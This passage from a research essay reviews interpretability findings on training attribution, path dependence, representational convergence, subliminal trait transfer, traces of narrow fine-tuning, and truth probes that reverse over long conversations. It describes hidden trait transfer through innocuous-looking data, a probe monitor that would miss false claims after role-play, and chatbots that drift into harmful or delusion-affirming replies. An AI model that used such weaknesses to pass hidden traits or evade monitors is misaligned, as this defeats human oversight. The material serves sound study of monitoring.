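In the second experiment, the researchers trained transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses. They left out of the training data sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. Testing the network on the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned, because a network that counts accepts them all.

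According to singular learning theory, a learner should prefer whichever of two equally accurate solutions has the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find sequences that would raise the coefficient of one solution more than the other. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two too many opening or closing parentheses, and the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones for more of their length. Both solutions reject all of these sequences, so the labels of the added examples don't favour either one. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

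| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

All 100 networks in the second row learned to count, and in the third row, more networks learned the nesting rule than before. The examples look irrelevant to which rule a network learns, but their effects were large. These results are the best evidence in the paper that susceptibilities can guide training.

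The theory did less well than the table suggests. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered the coefficients of both solutions, with that of the nesting solution falling much further. The networks therefore moved in the predicted direction, though the theory had not predicted the reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation, which was also the problem with removing the 6. Their method also needed examples of both solutions before it could favour one, so it can't yet steer a network towards a mechanism that no earlier network has learned. And since the experiment compared only three data sets, it doesn't establish that using susceptibilities to choose sequences works better than a thoughtful person's judgment.

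### Changing the data and retraining

Instead of relying on estimates, researchers can also compare networks trained on deliberately different data. In 2024, Qin and colleagues trained language models on text of varying syntactic complexity. According to Biderman and colleagues, the composition of the data determined whether these models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. One shortcut for forming questions is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. It works for "The dog has barked" but fails for "The dog that can swim has barked", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the correct one to move is "has".

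An experiment of this kind does not require a Hessian or the assumption that the change is small. But complex sentences also tend to be longer and to use different words, so the researcher has to hold those properties constant or risk attributing the effect to the wrong one. Each comparison also takes several training runs, and the result is the average effect of a kind of data across those runs, so it does not show how a single sentence affected a particular model.

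Retraining also provides evidence about internal structure only if someone looks inside the new networks. More than one mechanism could enable a model to form questions correctly. The same objection applies to the parentheses experiment, in which researchers used accuracy on the excluded sequences to judge which algorithm a retrained network had learned. The induction experiment is stronger on this point because Wang and Murfet measured the attention heads themselves. Together with the timed intervention in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, it is good evidence that attribution can connect a broad kind of text with a simple, well-understood circuit in a small model.

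The evidence does not yet link individual training examples to individual features. MAGIC's accurate predictions concern losses, and the match between clusters and SAE features was not tested by retraining. To test the link directly, researchers could choose one feature, such as the one for plural nouns, and estimate which training examples contributed most to it in a particular run. They would then repeat the run with the same initial weights and data order, once without those examples and once without an equal number of similar examples with low estimated influence. If attribution works for features, the feature should be weaker after the first rerun than after the second, even after allowing for any change in its direction.

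## Do different training histories leave different internal states?

Researchers can change a network's training history slightly, by leaving out a few sentences, or substantially, such as by teaching two networks the same tasks in opposite orders. After a large change, they can train both networks in exactly the same way and see whether they still differ. If a difference remains, training is path dependent, meaning that the result depends on earlier training even when the final training is the same.

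The experiments test how much anyone can infer about a network's internals from its behaviour and its final training conditions. People who regard history as a detail would expect networks that end up doing the same job to do it in much the same way, so that an explanation of one would largely carry over to the others. If the internals stay different, networks with the same test score can have different internal states, and a researcher who has explained one may be wrong about another. Neither outcome would refute the screening-off argument, since any lasting difference between two networks has to be somewhere in their weights.

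### Measuring whether activations agree

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron doesn't work, because they can carry the same information in different neurons or along different directions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues developed in 2019, avoids this by comparing how each network arranges a set of inputs. Researchers run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, they compute the linear version as

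CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if nothing in one correlates with anything in the other.

Lower CKA scores are harder to interpret. Suppose one network has a single neuron, with activations of 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four inputs, so it separates the first two inputs from the last two. A second network has the same neuron plus another with activations of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their CKA is 0.71, even though the second network contains everything the first one does. If the extra neuron's activations are twice as large, the score falls to 0.24, because the largest activations dominate it. A probe could still read the original distinction perfectly from either network. CKA therefore doesn't show which information differs or whether either network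 uses it.

Unrelated networks can also have similarity scores well above zero when their layers are wide and they are compared on few inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score expected by chance is roughly d/n, where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs.

### Opposite orders, then identical training

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Ertuğrul Mutlu trained pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for another ten, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order and a fresh optimiser state.

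Mutlu scored the difference between the two networks in each pair as 1 minus their average CKA over two layers. A pair counted as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Within 10,000 updates, 16 of the 20 pairs matched, and their average difference at that point was 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153). Chance similarity would make the networks look more alike, but it is a minor problem here because the layers had at most 128 values for each of 2,000 images.

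Further training on the same data did not remove the difference. In five longer runs, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000 (roughly 128 passes through the data). The result did not depend on splitting the digits into two groups. When one task used upright digits and the other used the same digits rotated 90 degrees, all five pairs matched in accuracy but still differed by 0.162.

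The networks kept much the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the activations from each network after 10,000 updates. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the two sets of classifiers differed in accuracy by at most half a percentage point. With 50 per digit, the classifiers trained on networks that had started with digits 0 to 4 were 0.58 percentage points more accurate. The histories therefore seem to have affected mainly how the networks arranged the information.

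The biggest weakness is a missing baseline. Two networks that learn the same tasks in the same order, but with the images shuffled differently within each task, would probably also end up somewhat different. Mutlu reports no such pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the tasks. Ordinary randomness can matter a good deal. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that three ways of interpreting models consistently gave different results for models that differed only in their random seeds.

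A shuffle is part of training history, so a difference of 0.13 between shuffled pairs would still be path dependence. But it would be much less useful for explaining a network, because a researcher can infer almost nothing about what the network learned from the order of two pictures of a 7. The higher score after 50,000 updates looks at least as much like two networks gradually diverging as like a lasting effect of the first task. Mutlu doesn't claim that the difference grows, since the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

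Equally accurate networks can also behave differently. After 10,000 updates, the networks with the two histories got 1.4% and 1.5% of the test images wrong on average, and the two networks in each pair disagreed on 2.7%. Two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if these figures cover the same images, nearly every image that one network got wrong, its partner got right. Someone could find that difference by comparing the networks' answers, without looking at any activations.

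Mutlu presents the study as evidence that the effect exists in a small network, not as an estimate of its size in large ones. The training settings may also have favoured lasting differences. Training used no weight decay, the pressure that removed the memorised answers from the modular addition network. The networks also used ReLU, which has zero slope for negative inputs, so a neuron that is never active gets no gradient. Replacing ReLU with a version that has a small slope for negative inputs reduced the difference after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The reduction appeared in all five pairs, but with so few pairs it was not statistically significant.

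### Raising a setting and lowering it again

In physics, a system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is gone. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports hysteresis in Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Pollanen trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. A setting called β scales the preference term. Pollanen treats a larger β as greater pressure to fit the preferences, although in DPO's usual derivation a larger β also penalises departures from the starting model more heavily.

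Some runs used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Others used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. The table gives averages over five seeds. A positive number means the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

| Test | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

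The runs that went through the higher setting did worse despite training for twice as long, which Pollanen thinks makes the result more striking. But further preference training can itself harm other abilities. In Pollanen's experiments with LLaMA-2-7B, models that fitted the preferences better were worse at logic (r = −0.91). Training for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have separated the effect of the path from the effect of the extra steps, but Pollanen doesn't report such a run.

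The tests were also small, with three questions on logic, four on format and two on false claims. They compared answer probabilities and did not examine activations, so even with the right control, the experiment would show path dependence in behaviour but not how the models differ internally.

There is better evidence that early training can have lasting effects on behaviour. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, which first appeared in 2017, Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image classifiers on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first few dozen epochs, long training on sharp pictures did not fully restore their accuracy. Turning the pictures upside down for the same period did no lasting harm. However, the damage from blurring lowers a network's test scores, so this isn't a case of networks behaving the same while having different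 internal states.

### Equal scores, different rules

Hidden differences are easier to find when more than one rule fits the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on a parentheses task much like Wang and Murfet's, where both a nesting rule and a counting rule fit the training data. For each combination of settings, they used five sets of initial weights and three orders of the data. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on new sequences of the kind they had trained on.

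The networks fell into clusters based on how they classified sequences where the two rules disagree. Most followed one rule or the other, and networks with two or three layers could learn either, depending on their settings and random seed. A third, smaller cluster, which contained only one-layer networks trained without weight decay, accepted any sequence that began with an opening parenthesis. Other such networks often seemed to go through a stage of doing the same before they learned to count.

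Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is a vestige of early training that the network has learned to suppress on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones. They did not identify the circuit responsible, so this remains a hypothesis, but the intermediate checkpoints and the effect of weight decay both fit it. The rule is also a good candidate for the kind of leftover Saphra had in mind, one that ordinary tests would miss but that still affects what the network does.

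The researchers could tell the nesting networks from the counting ones without checkpoints. In a nested sequence, the closing parentheses up to any point never outnumber the opening ones. In some finished networks, certain heads attended differently to positions that broke this condition. Networks whose heads did this on familiar sequences usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, so they were reliable signs of the rule but not the mechanism behind it. This result favours studying finished networks, although the researchers had to compare many of them to learn what the heads indicated.

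Biderman and colleagues link such clusters to separate basins in the loss landscape, citing a 2023 study of text classifiers by Juneja and colleagues. Roughly, two networks are in the same basin if the loss stays low along a straight line between their weights. Networks in different basins have a region of higher loss between them, which would help explain why further training on the same data often leaves a network with the rule it already has.

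*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares networks whose behaviour matches much more closely. It uses pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position, so the picture shows almost everything the network does. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

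In a bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth and leave the rest intact, whereas similar changes to the network trained to draw the same skull tended to distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because separate parts of the picture interfere with one another. They hypothesize that large models have the same problem, but a few small networks can't establish that. Breeding and gradient descent are also different search methods, so the comparison varies much more than the order of training. It is still a clear case of the same output coming from very different internals, and the researchers found the difference by examining the finished weights.

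### A shared starting point

A network's initial weights are also part of its history, and they can affect what it learns from new data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" language model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when it had the same base model as the teacher.

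The cause is easier to see in a version with handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher and a student that start from the same weights and have a few extra outputs that play no part in naming digits. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student then sees only random noise and learns to copy the teacher's extra outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a student that copied three extra outputs classified more than 50% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

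Let the shared starting weights be θ₀ and the teacher's weights after training θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs on a noise image differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent towards matching them changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and Δ is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

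The overlap is never negative, so whatever the image contains, the student's weights move partly in the direction that the teacher's weights moved while it was learning digits, unless the two sets of outputs already agree. The calculation doesn't guarantee this for a student with different initial weights, because its outputs also differ from the teacher's for other reasons.

Two students could therefore pass all the same tests and still learn different things from the same list of numbers, because only one of them started with the teacher's initial weights. A full snapshot of their current weights contains this difference, but nobody would find it by examining either student alone, because it concerns how each student relates to the teacher.

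A shared starting point may not be strictly necessary. A later version of the research, published in *Nature* in 2026, adds digit experiments in which the effect occurs between networks with different initial weights, according to a DAIR.AI summary also titled *Subliminal Learning*.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how robust the effect is in language models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Their title is too broad, because the digit networks show the effect with ordinary training of all the weights. The title's claim also can't be checked for the OpenAI models in the original experiments, because OpenAI doesn't publish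 the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

Nief and colleagues also found that the context could hide what a model had learned. They fine-tuned student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, always using the same system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the context). With that prompt, the best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about preferences. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% measured before fine-tuning. Someone who tested it only without the prompt could easily have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

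### Evidence that networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are becoming more alike. They found that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations agree more closely, and they suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Vision and language models learn from different data with different objectives, so their training histories differ far more than those of Mutlu's pairs. If they converge anyway, history should matter less as models improve.

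Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Some activations had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were images, which raises CKA by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and recorded a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceeded. They then rescaled each real score s as

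calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below zero counted as zero. If τ is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17. Before this correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

Calibration affected another measure much less. For each item, Gröger and colleagues found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models shared. The overlap expected by chance is only about 1%, however wide the models are. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

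In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. They linked each model's items in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every item with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two trees shared. This overlap also generally grew with the models' capability. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree.

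However, their requirement can be very strict. At the middle setting, a shared link counts for only 0.37 if its lengths in the two models differ by 1%, and for almost nothing if they differ by 10%. Unsurprisingly, a vision model and a language model fail such a strict test.

All this is compatible with Mutlu's result. Networks can become more similar in which images they place close together while still differing by CKA, and a trend towards similarity doesn't show how much difference remains. Mutlu did not measure how much the networks' sets of neighbours overlapped, so it isn't known whether learning the digits in a different order changed which images were close together.

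*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging on. It adds that the similarity depends on the inputs used for the comparison as well as on the models. Landau and Keren object that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same things. Two networks could also arrange a set of images similarly and still compute their answers differently. A high similarity score is therefore a reason to test an explanation of one network on the other, but not enough to assume that it applies there.

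### Subtracting the earlier model

If training leaves a trace, researchers may be able to work backwards from the trace to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 language models that had been through fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and computed

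δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

where h_j is the activation in the middle layer at token j, for each of the first five tokens. To interpret these vectors, they inserted them into the model's activations on a simple prompt and recorded which words became probable. They also used them for steering. After fine-tuning on the baking facts, for example, one model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

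Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With five chances to question the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 chances. The agents were less successful at getting specific details right, at 30% and 1% respectively.

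The traces seem to come from overfitting to repetitive data. The examples in a narrow data set share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When the researchers removed the component along δ, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Failing to find a trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has had no special training.

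Defenders of snapshot analysis can reasonably count this result in their favour, because the effects of fine-tuning were present in the models' current activations and could be read without the training data. But the method also needs the original model, which is an earlier checkpoint and so a piece of training history. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model cannot do the subtraction. The earlier checkpoint doesn't have to be the immediately preceding one, since the agent did about as well when the researchers used the version from before chat training.

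Even when both models are available, the trace shows what a model learned more reliably than how it learned it. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats by training only on number sequences, as in the owl experiment. The subtraction produced words like "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent wrongly concluded that the fine-tuning data had been about cats and pets. It still received full marks, because the grading covered only the preference the model had learned.

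## How internal states change during a conversation

Unlike fine-tuning, a conversation changes a model's activations but not its weights. To monitor a conversation, researchers usually fit a probe on short prompts and apply it to later messages. They assume that a direction in activation space that separates true answers from false ones in the first message still does so in the fiftieth. On the contextual view, this assumption is unsafe because the same direction may mean different things at different points in the conversation.

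The view is consistent with the screening-off argument, since a full snapshot contains the whole conversation. It is a criticism of using a probe fitted in other contexts to interpret an activation.

### A probe for factual answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this practice on Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model with 27 billion weights, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They assembled yes/no questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and about the model itself, such as whether it is a large language model. They balanced the questions so that "Yes" was right as often as "No". They ran each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if Gemma had given that answer, and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a logistic regression on these activations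 to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Using both answers let them see how the model represents an answer it would not have given.

To follow the probe through a conversation, they computed a margin for each set of questions:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability (w·h + b in the earlier notation), a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. Suppose the question is "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective experiences, and the researchers count "No" as factual. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If "No" scores −2 and "Yes" scores 1 later in the conversation, the question adds −3, and the probe ranks the answers in the wrong order. The margin depends only on the difference between the two scores, so if both original scores fell by 4, the question would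 still add 3.

### Opposite day

A very short script reversed the scores from the first version of the probe. In the script, the user announces that it is opposite day, and the model answers two questions wrongly, for instance by placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. When new science questions followed, non-factual answers scored higher than factual ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

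Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect whichever answer suits the instructions, which is normally the factual one. So they trained a new probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day script, so that it had to score factual answers highly either way. They used this stricter probe in the experiments on longer conversations.

### Two conversations that reverse the probe

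One of these conversations is about a chatbot's consciousness and comes from an earlier publication. In the other, which a language model wrote, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma produced neither conversation, but the researchers placed each one in Gemma's context as though Gemma had written the chatbot's replies, and tested the probe at successive turns.

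In both conversations, the margin for the general questions stayed roughly constant. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin started positive and ended negative. This reversal appeared at the first layer where the probe was reliable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers. Gemma's own answers also changed, and the table gives the percentage it got right.

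| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma got every question about chakras wrong. Guessing would be right half the time, so it had not just become unsure. The effect also reached beyond chakras, since accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the chatbot had called itself a god. Accuracy on general knowledge held up well. The consciousness results are harder to interpret because some of the answers counted as factual are open to dispute.

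The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, reusing the user's messages with small changes to fit its replies. The probe reversed in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on a script that Gemma would never have written. The test can't show whether producing the words makes a difference, because a network computes the same activations from the same text whoever wrote it.

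### Roles, stories and corrections

The reversal can appear and disappear quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claimed that they were conscious and the other denied it. The margin swung back and forth depending on which part Gemma played. In another test, the researchers ended the chakra conversation with an extra exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the chatbot criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially towards the factual answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

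Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had asked for, and changed somewhat more after one in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. Strange content in the context is therefore not enough to produce the full effect. Whether the chatbot makes the claims in its own voice seems to matter, although the stories also differ from the conversations in other ways, such as having no user who keeps pressing the point.

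Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals. The 4B model hardly changed, which may mean only that it uses its context less.

### What the probe may have measured

If the conversation had changed what the direction represents, the probe should also have failed on unrelated questions. It mostly didn't, which is good evidence against a change in meaning across all topics. The direction's meaning might have changed for only one topic, but it is hard to say how that would differ from a change in how the model assesses that topic.

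Under that alternative, the direction still marks what the model treats as true, but the conversation changed which statements it treats as true. This fits the contrast between general and topical questions. If it is correct, the change should also affect anything that depends on those statements. After the chakra conversation, for example, the model should rely on claims about chakras when it gives health advice, even if nobody asks whether they are true. The experiments did not test this, but they are evidence against a lasting change of assessment, because the assessment would have had to reverse with every message in the scripted argument.

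The probe may also have detected something that usually accompanies a factual answer, such as whether the answer suits the speaker, rather than factuality itself. The opposite-day script exposed a fault of this kind in the original probe, and the stricter probe's training included only that one misleading context. In both of its training contexts the speaker was an ordinary assistant, though in one it was playing a game. If this explanation is right, training a probe on many role plays, with characters who assert different falsehoods, should produce a direction that still separates true answers from false ones in new conversations. Repeated failures to find one would make it more plausible that the model's assessment changes. A method that looks for such a direction without labelled answers also reversed on the topical questions, and after long conversations it often did worse than chance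 even on the general ones.

Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role play. They think that the representations reorganise to fit whatever part the model is playing, rather than because its knowledge or "beliefs" change. The argument and the weak effect of stories support this explanation. Although role play explains the reversal, it doesn't explain what the direction represents. A model could compute whether a statement is true, whether its current character would affirm it, or both, and people with different theories of content may disagree about which of these an activation represents. The evidence so far fits a probe that tracks what the current speaker would affirm at least as well as it fits a change in the model's assessment of what is true.

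In either case, a chatbot monitor that interrupts whenever the probe classifies an answer as non-factual would let the false claims about chakras through and might flag a correction. Sparse autoencoders carry a similar risk if their features change meaning within a context.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied few conversations and concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. Asking the question might also change the role the model is playing. They haven't identified the mechanism behind the reversal. Because they read the activations after the answer was already in the context, they could not check whether the direction influences the model's answer.

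### Steering with the opposite effect

They therefore ran a separate steering experiment with a different direction, fitted to the token just before the answer, where activations predict whether "Yes" or "No" is correct. With no earlier text, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to every question. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, it had about the same effect as with no earlier text.

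This is the most direct evidence for the contextual view, because the researchers added the same vector to the same network and got the opposite effect. But it comes from only one of the two conversations, and the steering direction is not the one that reversed in the probe experiments. The result shows that an intervention that works on short prompts can have the opposite effect later in a conversation, but not how often this happens.

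### The assistant axis

If role play explains these changes, it would help to measure directly which role a model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built such a measure for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and collected 1,200 answers per character. They discarded the answers that were out of character and averaged the activations over the rest. The assistant axis is the average activation when the model behaves as its usual self, minus the average over the characters. The further an activation lies along this direction, the more the model resembles its default assistant.

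Adding the axis to models that had only been pretrained made them more likely to describe themselves as helpful people, such as therapists or consultants. This result, which could not have come from studying the chat models alone, suggests that chat training drew on a direction that pretraining had already produced, and that associations such as being an AI were added later.

Lu and colleagues then measured activations along the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models simulating the users. The activations stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened in all three models and with each of the three simulated users.

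A vector summarising the user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis in its reply (R² from 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the change since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. That is plausible, but to compare the two influences directly, they would need to test how much adding the previous position improves the prediction. The user's latest message also depends on the conversation so far.

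The axis is loosely related to behaviour. When the researchers assigned the model a character and then asked a harmful question, the model's earlier position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave a harmful answer. Angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons were more harmful.

To test the causal role of the axis, the researchers prevented activations from falling below a threshold τ along it. They call the method activation capping:

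h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. With τ = 5, an activation at position 2 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays where it is. Applied to several layers at once in Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. In one conversation, Qwen had assured a user with worried relatives that they weren't losing touch with reality. With capping, it responded more cautiously.

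The researchers derived the axis from separate answers and it still worked many turns later, which is some evidence that a direction can keep its meaning during a conversation. But they applied the cap from the first message, so the later activations also drew on earlier ones that the cap had changed. Capping only the last few messages of a conversation that had already drifted would be a cleaner test.

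People are already building tools that depend on such directions keeping their meaning. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, measured activations along six directions, for traits such as empathy and sycophancy, at every turn of a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B and displayed the results to users. In a study with 246 participants, the changing display helped people anticipate and judge the chatbot's behaviour better than a fixed one. The readings matched the strength of each trait that the researchers had requested in system prompts, with an R² of at least 0.90, but this doesn't establish that a reading means the same thing after a long conversation.

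### Drift in long coding sessions

The evidence about much longer interactions is behavioural. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents. At chosen points they copied the context, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy so that the session was unaffected. Another model scored the answer from 0, for stating a personal preference outright, to 3, for the usual disclaimer that an AI has no preferences. The researchers subtracted this score from the score for an answer given after meaningless filler of similar length.

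Of 23 models tested on excerpts from one session of 9,643 steps, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap often appeared early, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.68 after a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps but 0.68 after 25, and Claude Opus 4.1 never developed a clear one. Across all 57 sessions, drift did not accumulate as the work went on. It also changed little when the agent replaced earlier parts of its context with a summary. More recent models also varied widely, from almost no drift in GPT-6 to a gap of 1.20 in Claude Opus 5.

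The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. Over all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 according to the main judge, and five judge models disagreed on whether it was positive. Their rankings of the tested models were more consistent. The drift was also mild compared with that of a chatbot that calls itself a god. The models became more willing to state preferences, but their answers to questions about identity hardly changed, so they were still presenting themselves as AI systems.

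Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had effects of similar size, so the cause is more likely the kind of text in the context than the particular history of the session. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a replayed script can change a model's representations. The word "drift" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests that the model moves a little further with each message.

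A short exchange of about 78 tokens brought most models back to their usual answers. But in that exchange the model is told that it has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly gives it the answer that earns full marks. Ding and colleagues regard the exchange as a general reset rather than a specific fix for drift.

They also directly compared behaviour and activations in one test. A coding session had moved Qwen 3 32B's activations away from the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. Adding the axis back at layer 32 restored their position on the axis, but the score for the model's answers fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. The test used only four steering strengths at a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had capped activations at eight later layers of the same model. It also measured statements of preference, not harmful answers. Even so, researchers can't assume that a model is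 behaving as usual just because its activations have returned to their usual place on the axis.

### Where conversations between models end up

Conversations between two language models can develop in ways that neither model shows in a single reply. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, usually ended up expressing gratitude and then exchanging symbols, a pattern it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points.

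In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They used a separate language model to convert each reply into a vector representing its meaning. Although they describe the results as trajectories in "latent space", the vectors represent the text, not the debating models' activations.

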